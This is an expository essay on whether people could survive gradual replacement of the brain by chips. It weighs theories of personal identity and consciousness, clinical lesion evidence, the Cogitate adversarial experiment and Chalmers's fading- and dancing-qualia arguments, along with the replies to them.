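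A zombie (a being without consciousness) that inherited all your beliefs, memories and plans through the right causes would meet the definition of psychological continuity, so on this theory it seems to be you. Shoemaker would reject the example because he thought such a zombie impossible. His *Absent Qualia Are Impossible* defends an earlier argument against the philosopher Ned Block. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience.) According to the argument, if an unfelt state could do everything that pain does, including making its owner believe that she feels pain, you would believe that you felt pain whether or not you did. You could not then know from introspection that you feel anything. But you do know this, so no such state can exist.

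Someone who believes in absent qualia can reply that your belief counts as knowledge because, in your case, the feeling causes it. In a machine, an unfelt state might cause the same belief, and the machine would be wrong. If this reply works, Shoemaker's argument fails and the zombie is possible. Psychological theorists must then either accept that the zombie is you or hold that genuine memory requires experience. Remembering your tenth birthday, for example, may require the ability to relive it. Gottlieb allows that memories may involve such an ability, but denies that reliving them is what makes someone the same responsible person over time. So the theory does without consciousness only for those who accept that the zombie is you. Shoemaker did not need consciousness as a separate condition, because he thought it came with the right functions.

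### Are you a pattern?

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, expects to outlive his body. He observes that living things constantly exchange matter with their surroundings, so only the way the matter is organized lasts, like the shape water takes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. He concludes that he may be a pattern of matter and energy. If so, he would continue to exist in a computer that carried on the pattern.

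Patternists usually assume that the upload would be conscious. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who shares Kurzweil's hopes, claims that we could migrate to computers if certain assumptions about consciousness and personal identity are true. If the assumptions about consciousness are false, the upload might have a person's memories and skills but no inner life.

Olson objects that a pattern is the wrong kind of thing to be a person. Many things can share one pattern, as every copy of *Moby-Dick* in the original English has the same arrangement of words. Patterns also never change. If you move chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs take on a new pattern, but the square does not become circular. You do change, since you are sometimes awake and sometimes asleep. You could be a thing that *has* a pattern, but so is every other object. A dog has a pattern, yet nobody could send it by telegraph,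 however complete the description, so having a pattern does not explain how you could leave all your matter behind.

According to Olson, the best option for defenders of uploading is the theory that a lasting thing is made up of stretches of its existence, as a football match is made up of two halves, and that any stretches of any things make up a further thing. On this theory, there is an object made up of you until midnight and your computer afterward. If the computer had a mind like yours, this object would be a thinking being that moved from flesh to silicon. But the object exists whether or not anyone uploads anything, and countless other objects have your present thoughts too. "I" might not refer to any one of them, in which case there is no definite answer to whether you will survive midnight. Patternism also faces the objection that a machine could run several copies of the same pattern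 at once.

### Illusionism

Daniel Dennett also thought of a person in terms of organized information, but he questioned whether experiences have a private felt quality at all. He and Keith Frankish are the best-known defenders of illusionism. Illusionists accept that people see red and suffer from toothache, but deny that these states have a felt quality beyond everything the states do. They think the brain keeps track of its own activity in a simplified way, which leads us to judge that our experiences have such a quality. A still picture can appear to move, and we can explain this without finding anything in it that moves. Illusionists hope to explain our conviction that we have an inner feel in the same way.

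Dennett imagined a zombie that monitors its own inner states and also monitors its monitoring. It would complain of toothache, describe sunsets and insist that it was conscious. Dennett argued that our evidence of being conscious in some further sense is no better than the zombie's. On this view, you would lose nothing if chips preserved all the functions of your brain, including its monitoring of itself. If they preserved only your outward behavior, you might lose a great deal, such as your ability to notice your own fear or to dwell on a pleasure.

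Illusionism would also be a problem for consciousness-based theories. If it is true, nobody has phenomenal consciousness, so a theory that makes phenomenal consciousness necessary for survival implies that nobody has ever survived from one moment to the next. To keep the link between consciousness and survival, a theorist would have to redefine consciousness in terms of functions.

Many philosophers find illusionism incredible. An oasis can seem to be there when it is not, but, as Duncan's argument assumed, seeming to be in agony is being in agony. Illusionists answer that "seeming" here means judging or representing, and that a judgment need not have a felt quality. This removes the contradiction, but they still have to explain exactly how the brain produces such a persistent false belief. Until they do, it is reasonable to doubt that they have explained the feeling away.

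*Function and Phenomenology* offers a less drastic position with much the same consequences for Merge. It proposes that felt experience is real but *identical* to certain functions that carry information and control behavior. If so, chips that kept those functions going would keep the experience too.

Neither position settles which conscious being is you. Dennett took a person to be the organization of information in a body's control system, which suggests that an upload could be the same person. An illusionist who is also an animalist would disagree.

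### John's empty afterlife

Gottlieb sides with consciousness-based theorists about existence, assuming without argument that we are subjects of experience who continue through phenomenal continuity and that we cannot survive zombification. But he thinks "person" also has a practical meaning, on which a person is somebody we can hold responsible and who has reason to care about her own future. He argues that you could go on existing without being a person in this sense, or without being the same one.

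In Gottlieb's "Afterlife" case, a man called John dies, and someone whose stream of consciousness continues John's wakes up in heaven, so this being is John. But he has no memories, beliefs, desires or plans and cannot form any. He has experiences but cannot think about or report them. Gottlieb puts him on a luxury cruise and serves him lobster and bananas foster. John tastes the food but cannot recognize the taste as pleasant, want more of it, remember it afterward or tell a waiter what he is eating.

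Gottlieb adapts an example from Block to suggest what this might be like. You are so absorbed in a conversation that you notice only at noon that a loud drill has been running outside for some time. You presumably heard it all along without taking it in. All of John's experiences are like your experience of the drill before noon.

Some theorists hold that an experience cannot occur unless the mind could use it. Gottlieb's case is compatible with this view, because he distinguishes states that are *available* for reasoning and report from states that are actually *used* in them. Philosophers usually define access consciousness as availability. John's experiences may be available without ever being used, as a vase may be fragile without ever breaking. Gottlieb argues that because John never uses his experiences, he cannot build up the beliefs, intentions and memories that make someone a responsible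 person.

Gottlieb concludes that John, before his death, has no ordinary self-interested reason to care what happens on the cruise. The obvious objection is that he would care if he were going to be in agony. Gottlieb replies that a pain sensation differs from its painfulness, since some patients seem to feel pains that do not hurt. On some theories, a pain hurts only because the person feeling it wants it to stop, and John on the cruise cannot want anything. These theories are controversial, and anyone who thinks that agony is bad simply because of how it feels can accept the rest of the case and still expect John to dread it. Gottlieb's argument is more convincing about responsibility.

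In a second case, John murders Bill out of hatred. Just afterward, a machine wipes John's psychology without interrupting his stream of consciousness. He is now cheerful and forgiving, does not remember Bill and cannot understand how anybody could want to kill. Gottlieb thinks this man is numerically the same being who committed the murder, but not the same responsible person, and that we should not blame him for it. If John had only been drugged, he would still be a candidate for blame, because chains of memory and character would connect him with his earlier self. Gottlieb infers that remaining the same responsible person requires psychological continuity as well as actual access to one's experiences.

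Gottlieb applies this to a 23-year-old woman who met the clinical criteria for a vegetative state. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues asked her to imagine doing certain tasks while they scanned her brain, and her brain activity matched that of healthy volunteers. They took this as proof that she was conscious. Gottlieb replies that unless she can also access her experiences, she has lost what makes survival worth caring about. She may be a poor example, since it is hard to see how she could have followed the instructions without some access.

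Merge could therefore go wrong even if its chips kept the customer conscious. Her experience might continue while the chips that handled memory and reasoning no longer drew on it. She would still exist, but nobody could hold her to a promise. Conversely, a successor might remember and plan but feel nothing. Gottlieb leaves open whether such a being could be a responsible person. It could not be the same responsible person as you, because for beings like us that also requires being the same subject of experience.

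Suppose, then, that Merge's chips replace the tissue that now produces your experiences:

| Account | Must the chips be able to support consciousness for the merged being to be you? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Animalism | No | Your biological life must continue, so a wholly artificial being is never you, even if it is conscious |
| Psychological continuity, if Shoemaker is right about feeling | Not as a separate condition, because the right functions bring it with them | Your mental states must cause the later ones in the right way |
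| Psychological continuity, if the functions can occur without feeling | No, unless genuine memory requires experience | The same |
| Patternism | Not by definition, though patternists usually expect it | Your pattern must continue |
| Illusionism | No, if "consciousness" means a felt quality beyond the brain's functions | The functions must continue, and a separate theory must settle which being is you |
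| Gottlieb | Yes | To be the same responsible person, you also need access to your experiences and psychological continuity |
| Phenomenal continuity | Yes | The stream or capacity must be yours and not a new one |

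## How much of the brain can become a machine before the machine must be conscious?

If you cannot exist without consciousness, the only chips in Merge that have to support it are those that replace the tissue producing your experiences. Suppose surgeons replace a part of your brain that plays no role in producing consciousness, and the tissue that does produce it keeps working. You then keep the same capacity for experience in the same living matter, whether or not the new part can support consciousness. Even McMahan's strict version of the consciousness-based theory implies that you survive this operation.

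Cochlear implants already work in a similar way. They pick up sound and stimulate the auditory nerve, which lets people whose inner ear has failed hear again. The electronics pass signals to a brain that hears, but few people think the electronics themselves hear anything.

Schneider is more cautious. She told Horgan that if microchips cannot support consciousness, you would want to be very careful about adding even one, because it might affect your experience. That is sensible if any part of the brain might be essential to consciousness. Doctors can get a rough idea of which parts are from people who have lost a part or never had it.

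### Missing a cerebellum or a hemisphere

The cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, but a few people are born without one. *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) describes the ninth living person reported with the condition, a 24-year-old woman who went to the hospital with dizziness and nausea. Scans showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She had not walked unaided until she was 7, nobody could understand her speech until she was 6, and she had never run or jumped. But she was married with a daughter, and she understood and used words normally.

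*Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) adds a retired mechanic of 70 and an accountant of 55, whose missing cerebellum was discovered when she sought help for back pain. According to *Small but Mighty*, all the well-studied cases involve both motor and cognitive impairments. These people's brains also developed without a cerebellum, whereas adults who injure theirs can have trouble with planning and language and show blunted emotions. A bad replacement could therefore do a Merge customer real harm. But nothing in these cases suggests that experience stops, so the cerebellum, which holds most of the brain's neurons, could probably be replaced by unconscious machinery without ending anyone's consciousness.

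Some people also manage with half a cerebral cortex. In 2014 a 39-year-old man had a stroke that destroyed nearly all of his right hemisphere. Three years later he went back to part-time work as a graphic designer. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (*Case Report*, 2022) examined him when he was 45. He was fully alert, spoke fluently and scored 26 out of 30 on a general test of cognition. However, he was weak on his left side, had trouble recognizing incomplete pictures and could see nothing in the left half of his visual field.

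Other patients have lost the left hemisphere, and *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* notes that the right one can then take over language. A person can apparently do without either hemisphere, but not both. A list of parts that are safe to replace would therefore be misleading, because one hemisphere can be replaced safely only if the other still works.

Living cortex is not enough for consciousness, either. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut a hemisphere's connections to the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) reports brain-wave recordings from 10 awake children before and after such operations, which disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large part of one in three. Afterward,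 although the other side of the brain was awake, the isolated cortex produced slow waves like those of deep sleep, and its balance of slow and fast activity matched that of deep anesthesia and the vegetative state. The researchers tentatively infer that the isolated cortex had little or no awareness.

Other researchers wonder whether such a hemisphere might be an "island of awareness," with dreamlike experiences that nobody can report. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, found that a brain network that is active when people rest keeps working in these hemispheres. This is weak evidence of experience, since similar networks can persist in coma and under general anesthesia.

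### What keeps the cortex awake

A cut-off hemisphere probably falls into this state because it no longer receives signals from lower in the brain, especially the upper brainstem. David Fischer and colleagues compared 12 patients whose brainstem injuries had put them in a coma with 24 whose injuries had not. Ten of the 12 had damage to one small area, but only one of the 24 did, according to Neuroscience News' *Insight Into the 'Seat of Human Consciousness'*. *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* (Grady, Boes and Geerling, 2022) concludes that the upper brainstem is the only place in the nervous system where a single small injury can cause a coma. Researchers have not identified which of its neurons are essential.

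The evidence about the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, is less clear. *When the central integrator disintegrates* lists damage to both sides of the thalamus as a possible cause of coma. Grady and colleagues point out that the thalamic injuries that caused coma or near-coma extended into the brainstem, and that injuries confined to the thalamus did not end wakefulness. In one experiment, cats that had lost almost the whole thalamus were awake and moving within three days. But patients in a vegetative state are also awake at times, so the cats' wakefulness does not show that experience survives without a thalamus.

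Even if an injury to a part of the brain reliably causes a coma, a replacement for that part might not have to be conscious. You would lose consciousness without a heart, but a plastic pump that feels nothing can keep you conscious. The brainstem may be similar. The cortex drifts into sleeplike rhythms when it receives no steady input from below, and a machine might supply that input. In cats that were comatose because researchers had cut through the upper brainstem, electrical stimulation of the basal forebrain, a region below the cortex, made the cortex's activity more like that of a waking brain. This is only a hint, since the activity does not prove that the cats experienced anything.

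On Duncan's account, the effect of replacing a part of the brain depends on whether that part is *directly* responsible for consciousness. If the upper brainstem only keeps the cortex running, an unconscious replacement would preserve your capacity for consciousness. If it helps produce the experience itself, the replacement could end you, even if the cortex stayed active. Nobody has yet found a way to distinguish these roles by studying injuries, because damage has the same effect in both cases.

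### The front of the cortex or the back?

The cortex is the most popular candidate for the tissue that produces experience. *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* compares 171 cortical injuries, of which 16 caused a prolonged loss of consciousness, 91 a brief one and 64 none. No single location in the cortex was associated with losing consciousness, but the normal relationship between activity in the damaged area and activity in the upper brainstem did predict it.

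Two prominent theories differ on which part of the cortex matters most for consciousness. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's power to influence itself as a unified whole. Its supporters think the relevant network lies mainly in a "hot zone" toward the back of the brain. In global neuronal workspace theory, you become conscious of something when your brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, is central to this broadcast.

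Supporters of both theories helped design a joint experiment and agreed in advance on what would count as a failure. Neutral researchers collected and analyzed the data. The group, called the Cogitate Consortium, tested 256 people and reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). They scanned 120 people with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and recorded the brain's magnetic fields in 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letterlike shapes, each shown for half a second, one second or one and a half seconds, and watched for a few rare targets.

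A computer using signals from electrodes at the back of the brain could tell whether someone was looking at a face or an object with over 95% accuracy, for about as long as the image stayed on the screen. With signals from the front, it was about 70% accurate, and only for a fraction of a second. The back also carried clear information about which way a face was turned. Neither the electrodes nor the MRI scans found this information at the front, although the participants could plainly see which way the face was turned.

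Both theories failed important tests, and the consortium declined to name a winner. Workspace theory predicted a second burst of prefrontal activity when an image disappeared and the viewer's experience changed. In the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized for as long as the image lasted, but they did not.

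The results fit somewhat better with the view that the details of what we see depend on the back of the brain. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a 2026 review of recordings made inside the skull, reaches a broadly similar conclusion. But the front may still influence what we see. *Ischemic lesions to the inferior frontal cortex slow perceptual switching* reports that an ambiguous image flips from one appearance to the other less often for people with strokes in that region. Participants in both kinds of study were awake and seeing something, so the findings are better evidence about which tissue shapes an experience than about which tissue a person needs to have any experience at all.

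### What today's implants replace

As of late 2026, no implant replaces the cortex that either theory considers essential. Most brain–computer interfaces only record signals from living neurons. Dignitas' *Brain-Computer Interface Technology's Impact on Human Personhood, Identity, and Dignity* describes a paralyzed 65-year-old man who imagined writing letters by hand while an implant in his motor cortex turned his brain activity into text. Nancy Smith, who was paralyzed below the neck in a car crash, played "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" by imagining pressing the keys. According to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*, it seemed to her as if the piano was playing by itself. Like Neuralink's implant, both devices leave the tissue they record from in place.

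Berger's memory prosthesis also sends signals back into the brain. When the hippocampus stores a memory, activity passes from an area called CA3 to one called CA1. In a trial published in 2018, Robert Hampson, Berger and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in both areas. They fitted a mathematical model to predict each patient's CA1 activity from the preceding CA3 activity, then stimulated CA1 in the predicted pattern while the patient looked at an image to be remembered. Performance improved by about 37% on a short-term memory test and about 35% on a later recognition test. But the device assisted the patient's hippocampus and depended on its signals, so the trial did not test what happens when a chip takes over completely.

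### Otto's notebook and the AI's opinions

If a chip took over someone's memory, would the memories in it still be hers? In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that parts of a person's mind can lie outside the head, a view called the extended-mind thesis. They imagined a man called Otto who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything down in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto, like Inga, already believed the museum was at that address before he checked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

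If Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, a store of beliefs can be part of a mind without being conscious, since a notebook feels nothing. They did not extend this claim to experience, which they allowed may depend only on what happens inside the head. Turner and Schneider also note that Clark and Chalmers used Otto to argue about where the mind ends, not about what it takes for a person to survive.

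Otto's notebook is always available, he trusts it without hesitation, and he consciously accepted each entry before writing it down. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether belief requires this conscious acceptance. That acceptance matters more when the notebook can add entries itself, as an AI connected to the brain might.

In *Surviving Cognitive Hybridization*, Christophe Facal, a doctoral candidate at McGill University, applies psychological theories of identity to AI-assisted brain–computer interfaces. Facal argues that these devices can separate access to memories from the links between earlier and later mental states, though the two usually go together in those theories. Your memories may remain accessible whether neurons store them or an AI reliably retrieves them. But if your beliefs and intentions start in the AI and you adopt them without reflection, the links may weaken.

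Facal therefore proposes that memory should count as yours because of what it does, whatever medium holds it. He also proposes that psychological connectedness should depend on whether a unified agent endorses her beliefs, reasons and intentions, not just on whether earlier states cause later ones. Suppose an AI reads your messages and concludes that a friend is lying to you. The belief becomes part of your outlook if you look at the evidence and agree, but not if you wake up distrusting your friend without having done so, even though the AI based its conclusion on your messages.

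This is a useful safeguard against manipulation, but it is less convincing as a condition for survival. People acquire many beliefs from what they see and what their parents tell them, without reflecting on them. Someone with severe dementia may no longer endorse much, but most of us think she still exists. Facal asks for a stable structure of endorsement, so a few unexamined beliefs might be acceptable, but then we need to know how many would be too many.

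Turner and Schneider raise a related worry about narrative theories, on which being the same person also requires you to understand your life as a connected story. Some wearable cameras take pictures throughout the day that can be edited into a record of your life. Such a record could strengthen your memory, but if you stopped making sense of your past yourself, you might end up with a biography instead of an autobiography. Turner and Schneider leave open whether it matters who puts the story together.

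Facal's proposal doesn't require memory or an AI's suggestions to be conscious. The agent who endorses the suggestions might have to be conscious, if endorsing something takes more than processing it in the right way. In that case, an unconscious AI could supply many of your thoughts, as long as your own brain stayed conscious enough to judge them.

### Merge, one year at a time

Suppose the Center for Mind Design carries out Merge in five stages, one a year, and its chips work perfectly but feel nothing.

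In the first year, the customer gets a link to an AI and a digital memory store. She loses no brain tissue, so her consciousness doesn't depend on whether the machine is conscious. If Facal is right, the danger at this stage comes from beliefs she has no chance to judge.

In the second year, surgeons replace her cerebellum and hippocampus. People can be conscious without a cerebellum, and patients who have lost both hippocampi are conscious too, although they can hardly form new lasting memories. The replacement chips therefore don't need to be conscious to coordinate movement and form memories.

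The third year is riskier because the chips take over the work of her upper brainstem and thalamus, and she could fall into a coma if the chips fail. Unfeeling chips can do this work if those areas only keep her cortex awake and supplied with signals. But if those areas also help to produce her experience, she may already be losing some of it.

In the fourth year, chips replace the parts of her cortex that produce visual experience. This is the first stage at which it clearly matters whether the machine can be conscious. If it cannot, she loses visual experience. She may still avoid the furniture, because the chips still process signals from her eyes and pass on the results. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex have a limited ability like this, called blindsight, and can point to objects they say they cannot see. The customer still hears, tastes and thinks consciously, so she survives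 on consciousness-based theories, just as a person who goes blind does.

To preserve her sight, the chips would have to contribute visual experiences to *her* consciousness, so that she saw a friend's face while hearing the friend's voice. If the chips had visual experiences separate from hers, she would still be blind.

In the fifth year, chips replace the rest of her cortex, and her survival may now depend on them. If the surgeons begin with the prefrontal cortex and the hot-zone theorists are right, she can remain conscious for a while, though unfeeling chips there might change her experience in subtler ways. If the workspace theorists are right, her consciousness could end when that region is replaced. If the surgeons instead replace one hemisphere at a time, the remaining one can probably keep her conscious until they start on it. Somewhere in the second hemisphere, though nobody can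 say where, she would lose the last tissue that could keep her conscious, perhaps abruptly and perhaps gradually. Once her whole cortex is gone, any experience she has must come from the chips.

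## Could artificial parts keep you conscious?

The staged version of Merge assumed that the chips, though they worked perfectly, produced no conscious experience. The customer's survival may depend on whether that assumption is true. Suppose the chips in her visual cortex do exactly what the neurons did, so that the rest of her brain receives the same signals as before. Unlike patients with blindsight, who say they cannot see, she would describe her friend's face, admire his sweater and believe that she saw both. David Chalmers argues that she would very probably have lost none of her conscious experience.

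### One neuron at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defends the principle of organizational invariance, which holds that two systems with the same functional organization in enough detail have exactly the same kinds of experiences. A system's functional organization consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside input. It does not include what the parts are made of. A description has enough detail if it settles everything the system is disposed to do, and Chalmers thinks a description of individual neurons probably does. The two systems must also be in matching states, since a sleeping twin with your wiring does not share your experiences.

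Many people find the principle absurd. Ned Block pointed out that the population of China, suitably organized, could carry out the functions of a brain, and he found the idea that this would create a group mind bizarre. Chalmers replies, as he does about silicon, that neurons seem no better suited to producing minds, yet they do. Conflicting intuitions about such cases don't settle the question, so he looks for a case that is harder to dismiss.

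Chalmers starts by supposing that his opponents are right, and that Robot, a silicon duplicate of you with your functional organization, feels nothing. He then imagines a series of beings between you and Robot. In the first, a chip has replaced a single neuron. The chip detects the electrical and chemical signals that reach it, computes what the neuron would have done, and sends out the right signals. In the next, a chip has also replaced a neighboring neuron, and the two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so they need chemistry only where they meet living tissue. The series continues until no neurons remain. Every being in it behaves as you would. Chalmers imagines each of them at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, surrounded by bright red and yellow uniforms and a roaring crowd.

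If you are conscious and Robot is not, your experience must either vanish suddenly somewhere in the series or fade gradually. If neither is believable, your experience must stay the same throughout, and Robot must be conscious too.

If experience vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron with a chip could take you from vividly experiencing a basketball game to experiencing nothing. With a switch between the neuron and its chip, someone could turn your whole experience on and off. Chalmers finds this very implausible because the known fundamental laws of nature contain no such jumps, and any particular cutoff would be arbitrary. In his work on uploading, he adds that we could replace the critical part, the one whose replacement ends experience, in ten smaller steps. Either experience fades over those steps or one of them is critical, and we can divide that step again. Eventually, his opponent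 has to accept fading or claim that replacing a tiny fragment of a neuron ends all experience.

Some physical systems have tipping points. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, discusses a proposal by Sebastián and Martínez that the vividness of experience, *H*, obeys the equation d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵, where *L* corresponds to the number of active neurons. When *L* falls below a critical value, *H* collapses to zero. But Mogensen notes that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think vividness obeys this equation. Even if it did, *H* would pass through every value on the way down, so experience would still fade, though perhaps quickly.

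Chalmers illustrates fading with Joe, who is about halfway between you and Robot. Where you see bright red, Joe sees faded pink. Where you hear the roar of a crowd, he hears a distant rumble, and where you have a headache, he feels a slight twinge. But Joe has your functional organization, so he exclaims over the bright uniforms, complains about the noise and, if beliefs depend on function, believes what he says. He is alert and rational, yet wrong about almost everything he feels. When you fall asleep, by contrast, your abilities fade along with your experience, and you do not insist that you are wide awake.

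The philosopher John Searle imagined that a patient like Joe would notice himself going blind. When doctors hold up a red object, the patient wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice say that he sees something red. Chalmers answers that the patient's belief that he is going blind, and his horror at it, would require some change in how his brain works. But the remaining neurons work as they always did, and the chips do what the old neurons did, so there is no such change.

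Chalmers concludes that experience most likely stays the same throughout the series of replacements, and that consciousness therefore depends on organization, not material. His argument resembles the heap puzzle, in which removing grains one at a time seems to prove that a single grain is still a heap, but he doesn't assume, as the puzzle does, that one small change never matters. He accepts that there could be intermediate cases but argues that people in them would be too strange to believe in. He says this makes his principle plausible but doesn't prove it.

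### Switching between red and blue

Even if Robot is conscious, it might see blue where you see red. The beings in between could then see intermediate colors, equally vivid, and none of them would be badly mistaken. Chalmers therefore needs another argument, which he calls "dancing qualia," to show that a duplicate's experiences are the same as yours.

Suppose that you see red and your silicon duplicate sees blue. Between you and the duplicate is a series of beings with chips in place of 10%, 20%, 30% of the brain, and so on. Red and blue are too different for every step in the series to be unnoticeable, so two neighbors in the series, who differ in at most a tenth of their brains, must have noticeably different experiences. Now suppose that the chips that make the difference are installed in your head as a backup circuit, with a switch that lets either the chips or your own neurons control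 the rest of your brain. As someone flips the switch back and forth, the apple on your desk looks red, then blue, then red again. You are staring at it, but you don't notice any change, because your functional organization stays the same.

Chalmers thinks this is absurd. He adds that the molecules in our neurons change constantly while the neurons' functions stay the same. If experience depended on such details, the colors we see might be changing back and forth right now without our knowing.

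In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) does not find it absurd that introspection could miss a real change in experience if the signals reaching the front of the brain are exactly the same. Chalmers can accept that this is conceivable, since he claims only that it is unlikely to happen. According to Mogensen, by 2010 Chalmers had come to regard the fading qualia argument as stronger than the dancing qualia argument. The fading argument also matters more for survival, because on a consciousness-based theory you could survive a change in how colors look to you but not a complete loss of experience.

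### Could you be that wrong about yourself?

Joe is supposed to be implausible because he is so mistaken about himself. Schwitzgebel (2026) replies in *AI and Consciousness* that gradual replacement may be the kind of situation in which introspection fails. The new parts are built to cause the same reports as the old ones, so the patient will say that she is conscious whether or not she is, and her report is not evidence of consciousness.

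Chalmers supports the patient's word with the general observation that rational, attentive people are not massively wrong about their own experience. But we have observed this only in people with living brains, so it is weaker evidence about someone whose brain has changed its material while keeping its organization.

Some living people do make mistakes this large. People with Anton syndrome have gone blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers responds that these patients' reasoning is impaired, while Joe's works as well as yours. Mogensen reports Block's objection that Joe's introspection is failing about as badly as it could. Calling Joe healthy because he functions like you assumes that only function matters, which is the point in dispute. Mogensen finds the objection reasonable but would not be surprised if Chalmers's supporters could repair the argument, since something about Joe is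 clearly bizarre.

Mogensen's own reply doesn't rely on Joe. It assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that an experience is a pattern of activity across the brain as a whole. If admirers of Aristotle replaced a bronze statue of him with gold, one tiny piece at a time, it would eventually become unclear whether the statue was bronze, but it would never become a bronze statue of somebody else. Similarly, suppose your experience of the game is a large-scale pattern of *brain* activity. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it counts as brain activity, and so less and less clear that you are having the experience at all. You never definitely have a paler experience, and nobody in the series is definitely conscious and badly mistaken.

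Some philosophers think that even vague words have sharp but unknowable boundaries. If they are right, one neuron does make the difference between being conscious and not, and Mogensen tries to make this less surprising. Suppose you write "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay bright until there is no sentence left. Experience might likewise represent bright uniforms until it stops.

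If surgeons replace all of a patient's visual neurons and nothing else, this reply prevents Mogensen from saying that she is blind but otherwise conscious, because she would then be badly wrong about her sight. He has to say that her whole experience survives, that all of it is gone, or that there is no definite answer. Likewise, the customer in the fourth year of Merge could not lose only her sight if her chips were true duplicates. People who go blind after a stroke are not a counterexample, because a stroke changes the pattern itself.

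Mogensen shows that someone who already thinks consciousness must be brain activity can reject Chalmers's argument without contradiction, but he gives no independent reason for that view. A patient whose chips perfectly duplicated the function of the neurons they replaced would therefore have a fairly good but not conclusive reason to expect to stay conscious.

### Can a chip do everything a neuron does?

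But the chips might not be perfect duplicates. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), Rosa Cao argues that the brain's processing of information is inseparable from its metabolism. A chip could easily add up inputs and either fire or not, but a real neuron does much more. As Schwitzgebel summarizes Cao's case, the length of a neuron's fibers affects when its signals arrive, and small differences in timing can have large effects. Its membrane contains tens of thousands of channels that respond to different chemicals. Nitric oxide, a gas that some cells release, passes through membranes and acts inside other cells. Blood flow and supporting cells called glia affect how neurons behave, and many changes build up inside a neuron long before they alter its firing. Schwitzgebel concludes that probably only another biological neuron could do all this.

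A computer could perhaps simulate these processes, but Cao notes that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes enormous computing power. A replacement neuron would have to keep up with the rest of the brain.

This does not refute the principle of organizational invariance, and Cao takes no position on it. The principle concerns what a functional duplicate would experience if one existed. As Chalmers points out, it is irrelevant to silicon if silicon cannot duplicate a neuron. In that case, it gives Merge's customers no reassurance.

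The duplicate may not have to be exact. Brains keep working as their molecules are replaced and as sleep, diet and temperature vary within ordinary limits, so a chip might need to reproduce only the activity that matters to thought and experience. But nobody knows which activity that is, and an approximate chip weakens the argument. Joe is hard to believe in because he functions exactly as you do. If he functioned slightly differently, a slight loss of experience would be much less surprising, and slight losses could add up over billions of neurons.

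Gualtiero Piccinini's account of computation suggests a related problem. According to Schwitzgebel, Piccinini restricts computation to processes that depend only on how their elements can vary, such as between 0 and 1, and not on what those elements are made of. You can do the same sum with voltages or beads. If part of a neuron's job depends on releasing nitric oxide, that part is not computation in this sense, and a chip cannot take it over by calculating alone. It would have to release the gas or something with the same effects. Chalmers's chips produce chemicals where they meet living tissue, but since nitric oxide spreads through its surroundings, many chips might have to keep producing it until very few neurons were left.

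The size of the new parts matters too. Suppose Merge replaced the whole visual cortex with one device that matched its inputs and outputs but worked differently inside. The customer would behave as before, but she would not be a functional duplicate at the level of neurons, so Chalmers's argument would not directly cover her. The extreme case is a lookup table, which pairs every possible input with a stored output. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, treats this as a clear case of a system with almost no potential for consciousness, because almost nothing happens inside it. Berger's memory prosthesis, which predicts one brain area's activity from another's, is far more sophisticated than a lookup table, but accurate predictions would not show that it works internally the way the hippocampus does.

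### Does consciousness need life?

Even a perfect duplicate might be the wrong kind of thing to support consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a theory called biological naturalism. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues against the idea that the right computations are enough for consciousness. In a passage quoted in *Only what is alive can be conscious*, he connects emotion, mood and the basic feeling of being alive with the predictions the brain makes to regulate the body. He thinks these processes are deeply rooted in our nature as living systems that constantly regenerate themselves.

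Schwitzgebel explains the appeal of linking consciousness to self-maintenance. A living thing makes its own components and maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings, a capacity called autopoiesis. Things can go well or badly for it, so it has something like a point of view. But Schwitzgebel finds no developed explanation of why consciousness would require self-maintenance. He also doubts that only organisms can maintain themselves. A solar-powered robot could find its own energy, detect faulty parts, build replacements and repair its shell. This would be cruder than the way a cell chemically rebuilds itself, but it might meet the minimal definition of autopoiesis.

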